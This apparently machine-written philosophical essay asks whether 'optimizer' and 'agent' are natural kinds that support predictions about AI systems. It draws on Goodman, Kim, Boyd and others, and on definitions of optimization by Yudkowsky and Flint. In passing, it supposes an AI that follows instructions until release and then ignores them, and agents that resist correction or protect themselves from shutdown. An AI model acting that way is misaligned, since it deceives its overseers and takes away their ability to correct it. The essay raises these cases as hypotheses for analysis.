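# Are "optimizer" and "agent" natural kinds that support predictions?

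## What makes a category support predictions

"Optimizer" and "agent" are two of the broadest categories in writing about artificial intelligence. An optimizer is, roughly, anything that pushes towards some results and away from others. Writers have applied the term to natural selection, which spreads traits that help organisms reproduce; gradient descent, which trains a neural network by gradually adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors; profit-seeking firms; people planning a journey; and some AI systems. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, and the usual examples are people, animals, firms and some AI systems. Researchers disagree about how to make either definition precise, but they still use the categories. Nobody can examine future AI systems yet, and a category that includes both those systems and familiar things offers a way to make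 predictions about them.

Philosophers call categories that support good predictions natural kinds. A natural kind reflects the structure of the world and not only the interests of the people classifying it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100". If a lump of metal is gold, it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and most acids will not affect it. Knowing that a shoe costs less than $100 tells us hardly anything else about it, because the category is based on a shopper's budget.

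### The form of the inference

Many arguments about AI share a pattern:

1. Natural selection and humans are optimizers (or agents).
2. They have property P.
3. This AI system is an optimizer (or agent) too.
4. So we should expect this AI system to have P.

P might be a tendency to gather resources or, in arguments that start from evolution, a tendency to produce creatures with aims of their own. All three premises can be true and the conclusion false, as in any argument from observed cases to unobserved ones. A more serious objection is that the premises may not even make the conclusion more likely. Jaegwon Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) gives the example "Everyone in this room is either first-born or an only child". Someone could verify this by asking everybody in the room, but learning that the first nine people are first-born is no reason to expect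 that the tenth is too (unless the host invited them on that basis). Learning that a few copper wires conduct electricity, however, is a reason to expect the next one to conduct.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called categories and properties like copper and conductivity "projectible". A property is projectible when finding it in observed cases gives reason to expect it in unobserved ones. Goodman also showed how hard it is to say why some properties are projectible and others are not.

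### Green and grue

Goodman's "new riddle of induction" uses an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, say New Year's Day 2099, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. An emerald that a miner digs up today is grue even if it stays green for ever.

Every emerald examined so far has been green. Each was also examined before 2099, so each was grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalization implies that an emerald first examined in 2100 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Everyone infers that it will be green, although the inference to blue has the same form. So an inductive argument's form cannot be what makes it good.

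Goodman argues, as Magnus (2012) explains in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, that the definition of "grue" combines two colours and mentions a date only because we start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before 2099, and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2099, and bleen otherwise". The definitions therefore can't settle which vocabulary is artificial.

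A similar puzzle arises in AI testing. Every test of a system before its release fits both the hypothesis that the system follows instructions and the hypothesis that it follows them until its release and ignores them afterwards. More tests of the same sort will not show which hypothesis is right. Choosing between them requires a view of what sort of thing the system is, which is one reason people use categories like "agent".

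Goodman made up a second word, "emerose", which applies to emeralds observed before a certain time and to roses observed later. Magnus finds it suspicious that Goodman treats the two words as the same puzzle. Green things sometimes turn blue, for instance when painted, but no emerald becomes a rose. The riddle can therefore raise doubts about either the property in a generalization or the category to which we ascribe the property. In the argument about AI, "optimizer" names the category, as "emerald" does in Goodman's riddle, so the question is whether it is more like "emerald" or "emerose".

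### What Goodman and Quine proposed

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. We should project "green" rather than "grue" because "green" has a long record of successful use in predictions and "grue" has none. The proposal matches what people do, but it doesn't explain why predictions using "green" succeed. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, adds that entrenchment makes good induction relative to a language, since a community with different habits of speech would have different entrenched words.

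It also gives no clear answer for "optimizer" and "agent". "Agent" has a long record of use in predictions, but most of that record comes from projecting from humans to other humans, and from animals to similar animals. The dispute is over whether it supports projecting from humans to neural networks.

In 1969, W. V. Quine answered the riddle by appealing to natural kinds. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds of which one is green and the other blue, and Quine held that this likeness lets us treat an observation of one green emerald as evidence about the other. His answer depends on similarity, which he did not think anyone could define satisfactorily. We have an inborn sense of it, and natural selection gives us some reason to trust that sense, because creatures that grouped things in misleading ways would have made poor predictions and left fewer descendants.

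This is only partly reassuring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) cites Quine's own example of colour. Things of the same colour seem alike to us, but science finds no deep similarity among them. Quine expected each science, as it matured, to replace the general notion of similarity with something more specific. A zoologist, for example, can ask how recently two animals shared an ancestor instead of how similar they are. If Quine is right, the impression that a wolf and a trained network are both "after something" is a starting point for inquiry, and we would still need to know which specific relation should replace it.

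Hatef distinguishes three kinds of entrenchment: in language, as Goodman held; in cognition, as Quine held; and in the world, as philosophers such as Richard Boyd and Hilary Kornblith hold. On the third view, a category is projectible when it corresponds to real causal structure, whether or not anyone has noticed. This standard is the most demanding. It is also the hardest to apply, because we can study our language and psychology more or less directly, but we depend on science to learn the causal structure of the world, and science itself relies on induction.

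### Jade

The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a chemist finds that a piece of jade is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, the piece is nephrite, and the result doesn't apply to jade in general. For this reason philosophers usually say that jade is not a natural kind. Magnus points out, however, that some generalisations about jade do hold. Both minerals are fairly hard, which makes them inedible and suitable for stone tools. Someone who knows only that a lump is jade can therefore predict that it will make a decent axe, but not what its chemical composition is.

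The division was not apparent on the surface. Françoise Longy notes in *Do we need two notions of natural kind* that "jade" showed all the features of a natural-kind term until the 1860s. The word was well entrenched, but its long use did not guarantee that it referred to a single kind.

Kim also uses jade as an example. Suppose millions of samples support "jade is green", and we then learn from the records that every one was jadeite. The samples still fit the generalization, but they are no evidence about nephrite. The apparent single law is two laws, one about jadeite with excellent support and one about nephrite with none.

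Kim argues that if we rejected this, confirmation would be absurdly easy. Copper wires that conduct electricity are favourable cases for "all copper conducts", but also for "everything that is copper or rubber conducts", because each wire is copper or rubber and each conducts. If the wires supported the broader sentence, they would support whatever follows from it, including that rubber conducts. We could then confirm any claim about anything by inventing a category that includes both that thing and cases where the claim is already known to hold.

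One objection is that any category can be split in this way. Emeralds are either African or non-African, and that does not undermine "all emeralds are green". Kim agrees that an "or" in a definition is harmless when the things it joins are relevantly alike, as African and other emeralds presumably are, and says it does harm only when they are heterogeneous. So it matters whether "optimizer" is like "African or non-African emerald" or like "copper or rubber", and we can't tell which from the word alone.

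Magnus's point about hardness and Kim's about colour concern different situations. We can safely predict that a piece of jade will be hard because people have examined both minerals and found both hard. In Kim's example, all the evidence comes from one mineral and the prediction is about the other. Arguments about AI can easily resemble Kim's example, when every optimizer shown to have P evolved biologically and the system in question did not.

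### One property at a time

Even the best natural kinds support some predictions and not others. Chemical elements are standard examples of natural kinds, and diamond and graphite are both carbon, but the hardness of diamond is a bad guide to the hardness of graphite. A category of very different things can also support a prediction that holds for all of them. Few philosophers would call positively charged things a natural kind, yet they all repel one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups together an up quark, a uranium nucleus and a water droplet with a positive charge.

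The question "is 'optimizer' a natural kind?" is therefore too coarse to settle any particular argument, because a category may support predictions of some properties in some range of cases and not others. Magnus discusses a suggestion by Paul Griffiths for grading this support. A generalization has more "force" the more reliable its predictions are, and more "scope" the larger the domain it covers. The two can conflict, since a wide category may yield many predictions that are less reliable than the few a narrow one yields. The pattern of exceptions matters as well as the success rate. If 95 per cent of a category have some property, it matters whether the remaining 5 per cent are scattered at random or are all of one type, particularly if the next case is of that type.

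The number of examples needed also depends on the property. Kornblith, whom Hatef quotes, argues that inference from a single case is "perfectly reliable" when the population is uniform in the relevant respect, which is why one sample of copper is enough to establish that copper conducts. Humans are close to a single case of general intelligence. An argument from humans to AI may still work, but it depends entirely on the claim that general intelligences are uniform in the relevant respect, and that claim needs independent support.

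A category may have sharp boundaries, have members that share a mechanism, or support induction. None of these properties implies either of the others, though people often conflate them.

Sharp boundaries are neither necessary nor sufficient for a category to support predictions. Chemical elements have sharp boundaries, since no atom has a number of protons between chlorine's 17 and argon's 18. "Footwear under $100" has them too, but they don't help us predict anything. Biological species have blurry boundaries and still support many predictions. An argument over whether a thermostat is an agent may therefore have no bearing on whether "agent" is a useful category for clear cases.

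A shared mechanism also doesn't guarantee that a category supports predictions, and apparently isn't required. Carbon atoms have the same nuclear structure in diamond and graphite, but the two differ in hardness, while jadeite and nephrite are both hard despite differing in composition. Philosophers disagree about how much a shared mechanism should count (Boyd's "homeostatic property clusters", for example, are properties that some causal mechanism keeps together). But even those who require one do so because they think it explains why induction works, which presupposes that having a shared mechanism and supporting induction are different things.

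### Looser sorts of category

There are two further possibilities for "optimizer" and "agent", and neither looks much like gold.

Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that the things we call games have no feature in common. Chess resembles poker in some ways, poker resembles patience in others, and a child throwing a ball at a wall resembles each of them a little. A family resemblance is a pattern of overlapping similarities among the members of a category, with no property or cause common to all. Such a category can support an inference from one member to another that closely resembles it, but it may not support any inference between members that have little in common besides the name.

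A functional kind is a category defined by what its members do, whatever they are made of. A sharp stone flake and a steel blade, for example, are both knives because both are used to cut. "Optimizer" and "agent" look like functional kinds on most definitions, so the dispute in the philosophy of mind about whether such kinds support induction applies to them fairly directly.

Kim uses pain to argue against categories whose members share a role but not a physical mechanism. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. Kim thinks we shouldn't expect the same of Martians, who also feel pain but whose psychology runs on a vastly different physical mechanism, if we accept that the effects of a mental state are due to the physical state that underlies it. A defender might answer that pain is one abstract property, that of being in some state or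 other that plays the role of pain. Kim replies that having this property just means being in the human state or the reptilian state or the Martian state, so the category is as mixed as before.

Ron McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, and many others reject Kim's conclusion that kinds of this sort are unfit for science. Psychology appears to use them successfully. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two explanations for this success. Some philosophers hold that members of a natural kind can have quite different makeups. Others suspect that the members are less different than they look, and that things that perform the same function must share the properties it requires.

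That second idea supports some predictions about knives but not others. Anything that cuts bread needs an edge harder than bread, so we can be confident that an unfamiliar knife has one. Whether it will rust depends on what it is made of, and we can't learn that about a stone knife from experience with steel ones. Kim's worry has the most force against predictions like the one about rust, and little against predictions like the one about the edge.

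### What the answers would mean for arguments about AI

John Stuart Mill held that the members of a real kind, such as sulphur, share an indefinite number of properties, so there is always more to find out about them, whereas white things share little beyond being white. If "optimizer" or "agent" were a kind in this strong sense, discoveries about evolution or human psychology would be evidence about AI systems in general, including about properties that nobody has yet thought to check.

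If "optimizer" and "agent" are functional kinds whose members share only a function, the inference holds only for properties the function requires. Someone arguing that such systems have property P would have to show that they could not optimize or pursue a goal without it, or at least not well, just as a knife needs an edge to cut. More examples of evolved creatures with P would add little support.

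On a family-resemblance view, anyone making the argument needs to say what specific feature this AI system shares with natural selection or a human being, and why P should accompany that feature. The word "optimizer" is then unnecessary. If the category combines different kinds, as jade does, researchers should look for the division between them and base predictions about AI on evidence from the kind that includes it. If the category reflects only our interests, as the price of a shoe does, we would have to study each system separately.

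The answer could well differ between the two categories and between properties. If evidence about humans turned out to have no bearing on whether an AI system has P, that would not be good news in itself, because it would remove a reason to expect P without giving any reason to expect its absence.

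## What theories of natural kinds would require of optimizers and agents

Copper is a better basis for prediction than "copper or rubber", but philosophers disagree about why. Their explanations set different standards for whether "optimizer" and "agent" are natural kinds. The strictest standard requires all members of a category to share an essence, while under the most permissive, a category is natural to the degree that it supports predictions.

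### Essences

Essentialists hold that all and only the members of a natural kind share some property, usually a microscopic structure, that explains the other properties they have in common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives copper as an example. Each copper atom has a single electron in its outer shell, and in solid copper these electrons leave their atoms and form a cloud that can carry a current. All copper conducts electricity because every piece has this structure.

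Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made the view popular in the 1970s. It explains how scientists can discover that people have misapplied a word. If the atoms of some yellow metal turned out not to have 79 protons, we would conclude that it had never been gold, however much it looked like gold.

The main objection to essentialism is that it excludes biological species. No genetic or bodily trait belongs to every tiger and to nothing else, yet a zoologist can predict a great deal about an unfamiliar tiger.

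For "optimizer" to meet this standard, all optimizers would have to share an internal structure that nothing else has and that explains their other common features. Finding one common to natural selection, gradient descent and firms looks hopeless. A precise definition would not be enough. Paul Griffiths points out in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?* that "superlunary object" is clearly defined as anything beyond the moon's orbit, but since Galileo the consensus has been that such objects do not form a natural kind. The narrower category of search-based optimizers, which search internally among options and score them by an objective they represent, has a better chance because the search might explain other things these systems do.

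### Homeostatic property clusters

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, keeps the requirement that a kind fit the causal structure of the world but drops the demand for an essence. The argument starts from a problem in John Locke, who held that nature makes things alike or different, but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". Suppose every sample of a substance so far has had a certain power because of how its tiny parts are arranged. We can expect the next sample to have that power only if we have reason to think its parts are arranged the same way. If people drew the category's boundaries arbitrarily, we have no such reason, and even a guess about the next sample would be baseless.

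Boyd concludes that when we want to use a category for prediction or explanation, we have to find its proper definition by investigating the world. The definition of "gene", for example, has to fit the facts about heredity. This requirement doesn't apply to categories with other uses, so we can define "fish fork" more or less however we like.

A homeostatic property cluster consists of a set of properties that often occur together and the mechanism or mechanisms that make them do so. A particular member may lack some of the properties. Biologists call a process "homeostatic" if it holds something steady, such as body temperature. Which properties and mechanisms belong to the definition, and how much each counts, are empirical questions.

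Species are Boyd's main example. Tigers tend to share a striped coat, anatomy, diet and way of hunting, but a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Several processes keep this cluster of traits together. Interbreeding spreads genes through the population, barriers to breeding keep out genes from other populations, and tigers living in similar conditions face similar selective pressures. Embryonic development also limits which variations can arise.

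These mechanisms allow exceptions but keep them rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives human height as an example. People inherit their basic build from their parents, and hardly anyone is taller than 2.5 metres. A malfunctioning pituitary gland can make someone grow far more than usual, but it also causes serious illness and often early death, so people with the condition are less likely to have children. In other species the mechanism permits almost no variation. The worm *Riftia pachyptila* lives at hot vents on the ocean floor and has no gut. It passes chemicals from the water to bacteria inside its body, which process them for it. A worm that lacked some trait its bacteria needed would not survive.

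So if we know the mechanism, we can work out which properties to project with confidence and under what conditions the predictions will start to fail. The same goes for diseases, which de Canson treats as kinds of this sort in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*. The underlying malfunction makes the symptoms, the prognosis and the response to treatment occur together, which is why a diagnosis based on symptoms can help a doctor choose a drug.

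The account also explains why natural kinds can have blurry boundaries. New species arise through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one. Boyd thinks a seemingly more precise definition that put each of these populations in one species or the other would be scientifically misleading, because it would hide the variation that evolution depends on.

Boyd extends the account to social categories, which matters here because firms are on most lists of optimizers and agents. The philosopher Ian Hacking had objected that classifying people changes how they behave, so that we partly create the divisions we claim to find. Boyd accepts that this happens but replies that classification affects behavior through ordinary causes, which we can study like any others. Language models could be affected in a similar way, because their training text includes many descriptions of AI systems.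 If calling these models agents made their successors behave more like agents, we could study that mechanism too.

Anyone who claims that "agent" is a homeostatic property cluster has to say what the properties are and what keeps them together. The properties might include finding another route to a goal when the first is blocked, planning ahead, gathering resources and resisting interference. In animals, natural selection helps explain why these go together, since an animal that hunted persistently but made no effort to stay alive would tend to leave few offspring. A language model instead learns from human writing and then from rewards for completing tasks, which might produce the whole cluster or only part of it. If persistence and self-preservation go together in animals because of selection for survival, then persistence in a model is only weak evidence that it will try to preserve itself.

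The problem with "optimizer" arises earlier, because it isn't clear which properties make up the cluster. Natural selection, gradient descent and firms all push towards some results and away from others. That is the reason for grouping them, so someone would still have to show what else they have in common.

### Counting mechanisms

The account needs a way to tell when two things have the same mechanism. Carl Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that convention partly determines both whether two mechanisms count as the same and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Two investigators with different purposes can look at the same facts and distinguish mechanisms differently.

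Evolution and the training of neural networks, for example, look like one mechanism if we describe both as a long series of small changes that tend to improve a score. They look like two if we add that evolution copies organisms with random variation, while gradient descent calculates which adjustments will reduce a network's errors. Both descriptions are true. The first may suit someone who wants to know whether a process will find good solutions, and the second someone who wants to know what by-products it will leave.

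Craver also sees a regress in this view. Liver cells in two people belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains each cell's properties. But then we have to explain what makes the two mechanisms the same kind, and if we answer by citing a further mechanism, the same question arises about that one.

Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, replies that the objection damages only one of the two uses of Boyd's account. The account can still be a good general explanation of what natural kinds are, even if it is a bad "cookie cutter" for deciding which categories qualify. This seems right, but it is a real concession, since most people who ask whether "agent" is a natural kind want a way to decide which categories qualify. The damage is limited because the choice of description doesn't determine whether a prediction comes true. Once someone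 has said which features of evolution and training they count as the shared mechanism, and what they expect to follow from those features, whether it does follow is a matter of fact.

### Clusters without a mechanism

Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, goes further and argues that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary to hold properties together. A thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism, but if its wiring is bad it won't keep the temperature steady, and a robot built to switch it back on whenever it fails could fail too. An up quark always has the same charge and spin, apparently without any mechanism to hold them together. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look almost identical but do not interbreed, so no exchange of genes keeps them alike. They had a common origin, and little has happened since to make them differ.

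According to Slater, prediction requires only that a kind's properties reliably occur together, whatever the reason. If five friends form a clique and you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there too. You don't need to know why they like each other's company, and you don't learn how long they will stay. Similarly, a system might be an agent only while it works on a certain task, and we could still use the category to predict its other properties during that time.

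Suppose a kind has the properties P, Q, R, S and T. The cluster is stable if, for many subsets of these properties, a thing that has the subset probably has most of the other properties too, and if this would still have been true had circumstances been different. The second condition excludes lucky runs. If a roulette wheel that we know to be fair lands on red fifty times in a row, we have no reason to expect another red, because even a tiny change in any of the spins could have broken the pattern.

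A category only has to be stable under the changes of circumstances that are relevant to its use. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, in which people of entirely Native American descent have blood of type O or type A. Lange describes this as an accident of history, since the small band they descend from happened to include no one with the gene for type B. A slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have changed that. An emergency doctor can still rely on the generalization, because nothing that could happen in the hospital would affect it. A category can therefore be stable enough for medicine but not for the study of human evolution.

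One objection is that we can't tell how far a cluster's stability extends without knowing what holds it together. Slater agrees that looking for mechanisms is often a good way to find out, but denies that the mechanism is part of what makes something a kind. His disagreement with Boyd matters little for gold or tigers, which scientists have examined in many conditions. It matters more for AI because developers keep changing the size of their systems, the training methods and the tasks. A cluster that appears in every current model may not be stable under further changes of this kind. If nobody understands the mechanism, researchers have to test for the cluster again after each major change.

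Some categories may support predictions without forming a cluster. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, describes a variation on the example by Manolo Martínez, with three people in a tense love triangle. If you see one of them at the mall, you can't infer anything about the other two, but if you see two together, you can infer that the third will stay away. Martínez thinks that some interactions between genes are like this. Agents might be too. Perhaps a system is likely to resist correction only if it has both a lasting goal and an understanding of its own situation. A study that measured these properties one at a time would miss this effect.

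### Kinds that share a history

Ruth Millikan's account starts from the idea, suggested by the fruit flies, that some things are alike because they were copied from a common source or from one another. If all the copies of a book have the same misprint on page 40, someone who has read one copy can predict the misprint in the next, although nothing has acted on the copies to keep them alike since they were printed. Barberousse, Longy and colleagues (2020), in *Natural kinds: a new synthesis*, report that Millikan proposed historical kinds because Boyd's account neglected history's role in making a species.

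Copying can't explain the similarity within every natural kind, because two atoms of gold are alike without either being a copy of the other. Copying also introduces errors, so relatives become less similar as they become more distant, and we can't tell from history alone which traits will last.

"Optimizer" fails this standard because natural selection and gradient descent have no common source. Animals do have common ancestors, and that alone can make evidence about one animal relevant to another. Language models are not descended from people, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is a kind of copying. This gives some support to inferences from people to language models about traits that show up in text, such as ways of arguing or making excuses, but much less to inferences about traits that depend on having a body. Models are also related to one another, because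 developers reuse training data and sometimes train one model on the outputs of another. A family of models might well be a better historical kind than "agent".

### The case of "emotion"

Psychologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about "emotion", another old and useful category. Griffiths holds that they should split the category because it covers states that work in different ways.

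Griffiths distinguishes basic emotions from complex ones, and thinks that findings about one sort will not reliably apply to the other. If somebody pokes you hard in the back, you spin round with a threatening expression and your body prepares for a fight. Basic emotions like this are brief and automatic. They begin before the brain has finished processing what it perceives, occur in all human cultures, and use ancient parts of the brain that we share with many other vertebrates. Deep guilt about the slow failure of your marriage is a complex emotion. It can last through hours of negotiation with your spouse and the lawyers, and can affect which demands you give in to.

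Griffiths's argument rests on a distinction from biology between two kinds of similarity. Some similarities between animals are inherited from a common ancestor, and these tend to be deep. Fear in humans and fear in chimpanzees probably involve very similar brain structures, even if the two species are afraid of different things. The leading account of how the human brain processes fear comes largely from studies of rats. Other similarities exist because separate lineages evolved similar solutions to the same problem, and these tend to be shallow. A rat and an octopus both respond to danger, but the more closely we examine how they do it, the more differences we should expect. Since psychology tries to explain the mechanisms behind behaviour, Griffiths concludes that it needs categories based on ancestry. In his view, "emotion" is more like "vitamin", which covers a mixed group of chemicals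 that have little in common except that humans can't make them, or can make them only in favourable conditions. Investigating vitamins in general is not a sensible project.

Louis Charland replies that emotions do share something important, since all of them involve felt evaluations of a situation and a few generalizations hold for all of them. Griffiths answers that this is too broad, because hunger, thirst and pain are also felt states.

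According to Taylor, the two sides mostly agree about the facts and disagree about how detailed the similarities must be, which Boyd's account doesn't settle. The better approach is to see which properties feature in successful predictions. In research on lambs, the broad idea that emotions involve appraising a situation led investigators to expect emotional behaviour, but they tested narrower predictions. A sudden event should startle a lamb and raise its heart rate, while an unfamiliar one should make the lamb turn to look and cause its heart rate to vary. Experiments supported both predictions. Taylor concludes that there is no definite answer to whether emotion is a natural kind, since the broad category helped to motivate the research but most of the predictions came from the narrower ones.

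"Agent" could easily turn out to give researchers a good reason to check whether AI systems protect themselves from being switched off, while the predictions that succeed come from a narrower category, such as language models that received rewards for completing long tasks. The narrower category would also need its own evidence. Some psychologists reject even basic emotions as natural kinds, and *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions* defends them by restating the theory so that experiments can settle the dispute.

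### Different mechanisms, same constraints

Kim's argument about pain in humans and Martians applies to any functional category whose members have different kinds of mechanism. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Whatever a member of the category can cause, it can cause only because of its physical mechanism.
2. The members have different kinds of mechanism.
3. So the members have different causal powers.
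4. A category is projectible only if its members have similar causal powers.
5. So the category is not projectible.

The weakest step is the third. Different mechanisms can share some effects, and often do when they operate under the same constraints. Griffiths mentions that bat wings and bird wings have similar aerodynamic properties, although their internal structure is radically different. To stay at a constant height, a flying animal needs lift equal to its weight, and lift is proportional to the density of the air, the area of the wings and the square of the speed. So an animal that carries twice as much weight as another on each square metre of wing has to fly about 1.4 times as fast, other things being equal. The same is true of aeroplanes, and it makes no difference whether the wing is made of feathers, skin or aluminium. But these shared aerodynamic properties don't support inferences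 about unrelated traits, such as whether bats lay eggs as birds do.

Kim's conclusion therefore fails for some properties of a functional category and holds for others. If a system must gather resources to pursue long-term goals well, we can predict that successful agents will gather them, whatever their mechanisms, but we have no similar reason to expect agents in general to get bored.

The constraint also has to apply to the new case. A hot-air balloon flies, but it floats instead of getting lift from wings, so the rule about speed doesn't apply to it. The rule supports predictions about things with wings, but not about everything that flies. Someone arguing about agents can make the same mistake by showing that some behaviour is necessary for systems with lasting goals and then applying the result to everything called an agent.

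### More than one correct classification

John Dupré doubts that there is a single best way to classify anything. Dupré's view, which he calls promiscuous realism, is that the world contains countless real similarities, and which ones are worth tracking depends on our interests. Barberousse and colleagues note that "lily" and "cedar", the kind of example Dupré uses, match no category in modern botany but support many successful predictions, so it would be strange to class them with arbitrary groupings such as white objects that weigh between 5 and 10 kilograms.

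Valero objects that Dupré's view makes it harder to say that a change in categories was an improvement. "Fish" once covered whales, starfish and most other animals that live in water, and it now covers roughly the cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. Dupré can say that both categories are real and useful, but the newer one also seems to support more interesting generalizations.

"Optimizer" and "agent" would probably meet Dupré's standard, but meeting it would not show that the terms support all the predictions people might want to make with them. For example, a company could sensibly use "agent" for any program that can spend money without asking a person first, because those programs need spending limits. The category's usefulness for setting limits would not show that the programs have stable goals.

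### Naturalness as a matter of degree

Sören Häggqvist, and Valero following him, propose that being a natural kind is just being projectible. They do so because the other theories exclude categories that scientists use successfully. Essentialism excludes species, Boyd's account has trouble with fundamental particles, and Slater's account may not allow for categories like the love triangle.

Valero accepts the objection that nearly every category predicts something, and treats naturalness as a matter of degree, with water near the most natural end and "discovered on a Tuesday" near the least. A category is more natural when it supports more kinds of generalizations and when those generalizations have fewer exceptions. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. For example, electrons have only a few distinctive properties, but they have them without exception.

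Critics have also argued that some natural kinds are hardly projectible. The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer gave the example of element 117, tennessine. Laboratories had made only six atoms of it when he wrote, and he said it was too unstable for chemists to learn its melting point or density. Valero replies that this confuses the predictions a category can support with what we have observed. Scientists have used models to predict that tennessine would be solid at ordinary temperatures and melt between 350 and 550 °C.

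This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make predictions about AI systems that don't exist yet, but chemists can say so much about tennessine because they have theories of the atom that work for the other elements. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory of agents. Calling a category natural to the degree that it predicts also doesn't tell us whether an untested prediction will succeed. For that we need some idea of why the category has worked so far, and mechanisms, copying and shared constraints are possible explanations.

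### How much can three examples show?

They also affect how to count the evidence. The following calculation is only an illustration, and its starting numbers are arbitrary.

Suppose three members of a category have property P, and we want to know how likely a fourth is to have it. Under hypothesis H1, all members share one unknown rate of P, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Under hypothesis H2, each member has P independently with probability 0.5, so we learn nothing about the others from observing some members. We initially consider H1 and H2 equally likely.

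If the three members are independent of one another, the probability that all of them have P is 1/4 on H1 (the average of the cube of the rate) and 1/8 on H2. The evidence therefore favours H1 by two to one, which raises the probability of H1 from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability that the fourth member has P is then 4/5 on H1 and 1/2 on H2, so the overall probability is (2/3 × 4/5) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 0.70.

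If all three instead inherited P from a single ancestor, they count as one observation. Both hypotheses give that observation a probability of 1/2, so it does not favour H1. The probability that the next member has P is 2/3 on H1 and 1/2 on H2, or about 0.58 overall.

More examples help only if they are independent. Ten independent members with P would raise the forecast to about 0.91, whereas ten copies of one original would leave it at 0.58. Real cases usually fall in between. Humans and chimpanzees inherited much of their psychology from the same ancestors, so a trait they share is weak evidence about agents in general. An octopus that had evolved the trait separately would be better evidence, though the same independence would make it a poor guide to the details of the human brain.

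The calculation also assumes that, if H1 is true, the fourth member has the same rate of P as the others. If the first three are animals and the fourth is a neural network, that assumption is what is in dispute. Relying on it repeats the mistake of predicting the colour of nephrite from samples of jadeite, and sampling more animals would not correct that mistake.

### Tests for the evidence

1. **Do the properties cluster?** Finding some of them in a system should make the others more likely, across systems of different designs.
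2. **Does something keep them together?** It might be an internal structure, a mechanism, copying from a common source or a constraint on anything that performs the function. Whatever it is, it has to be present in the new system as well.
3. **Are the observed members independent?** Ten models with the same training data may amount to little more than one observation.
4. **Does the property at issue depend on the shared part?** An aeroplane has to obey the rule about lift because it has wings, but it doesn't have to lay eggs.

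## Evidence from definitions: which systems count as optimizers

To find out whether optimizers share anything that supports predictions, we need to know which systems are optimizers. Writers on AI risk have mostly used one of three definitions. Eliezer Yudkowsky defines optimizers by how unlikely their results are, Alex Flint by whether they recover from disturbance, and Evan Hubinger and co-authors by what happens inside them. These definitions classify several important cases differently, including natural selection.

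### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, treats an optimizer as a process that hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. To measure its power, we rank all the possible outcomes by how much the process "prefers" them, and count those at least as good as the one that occurred. Then

optimization power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all outcomes)

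If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one a process achieves, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2^10. Each additional bit halves that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so this counts as 2 bits.

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), Yudkowsky counts both human intelligence and natural selection as optimization. He says that natural selection prefers more efficient replicators, so a preference in this sense doesn't require a mind. He adds that talk of preferences is an approximation, since neither humans nor evolution has consistent ones.

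The number of bits depends on how we count the outcomes. Suppose someone wants ten coins to all land heads. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so getting ten heads is worth 10 bits. But if we classify the outcomes by the number of heads, there are only eleven, from none to ten, and the same result is worth about 3.5 bits. With fair coins we can justify counting sequences, because they are all equally likely. It's much less clear how to count possible animals or possible futures.

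We also risk seeing optimizers everywhere, because any outcome is best according to some ranking. Yudkowsky therefore counts something as an optimizer only if doing so improves our predictions and no better description makes talk of optimization unnecessary. For example, if a coin always lands heads, we can say that without attributing a goal to it.

*Optimization*, a reference page that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, applies this test to the chess program Stockfish. It is much easier to predict that Stockfish will beat you than to predict its next move. By contrast, you can work out which pit a ball rolling down a complicated mountain will get stuck in by following the slope, but you would be wrong to assume that it will find the best route to the bottom.

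This test makes the definition useful for prediction, but it also makes whether a system counts as an optimizer depend on who is predicting it. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human as we predict a machine, from the movements of its parts. Humans would then count as optimizers for us but not for that mind. That is awkward if optimizers are a natural kind, since whether something is gold doesn't depend on who examines it. A defender could reply that Stockfish's wins form a real pattern whether or not anyone needs the pattern to predict them. That seems right, but the definition would then have to describe the pattern without mentioning an observer.

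### Recovering from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) offers a definition of this sort. Its main example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. The program starts with a guess, x, and adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by 0.001 and subtracts the result from x. If the guess is 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The program repeats this until x is very close to 1.41421.

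Suppose someone changes the guess to 1.9 while the program is running. The slope becomes about 12.2, so the next guess is about 1.888, and the program moves back towards the same answer as before. Most programs would crash or give the wrong answer if someone overwrote an important number.

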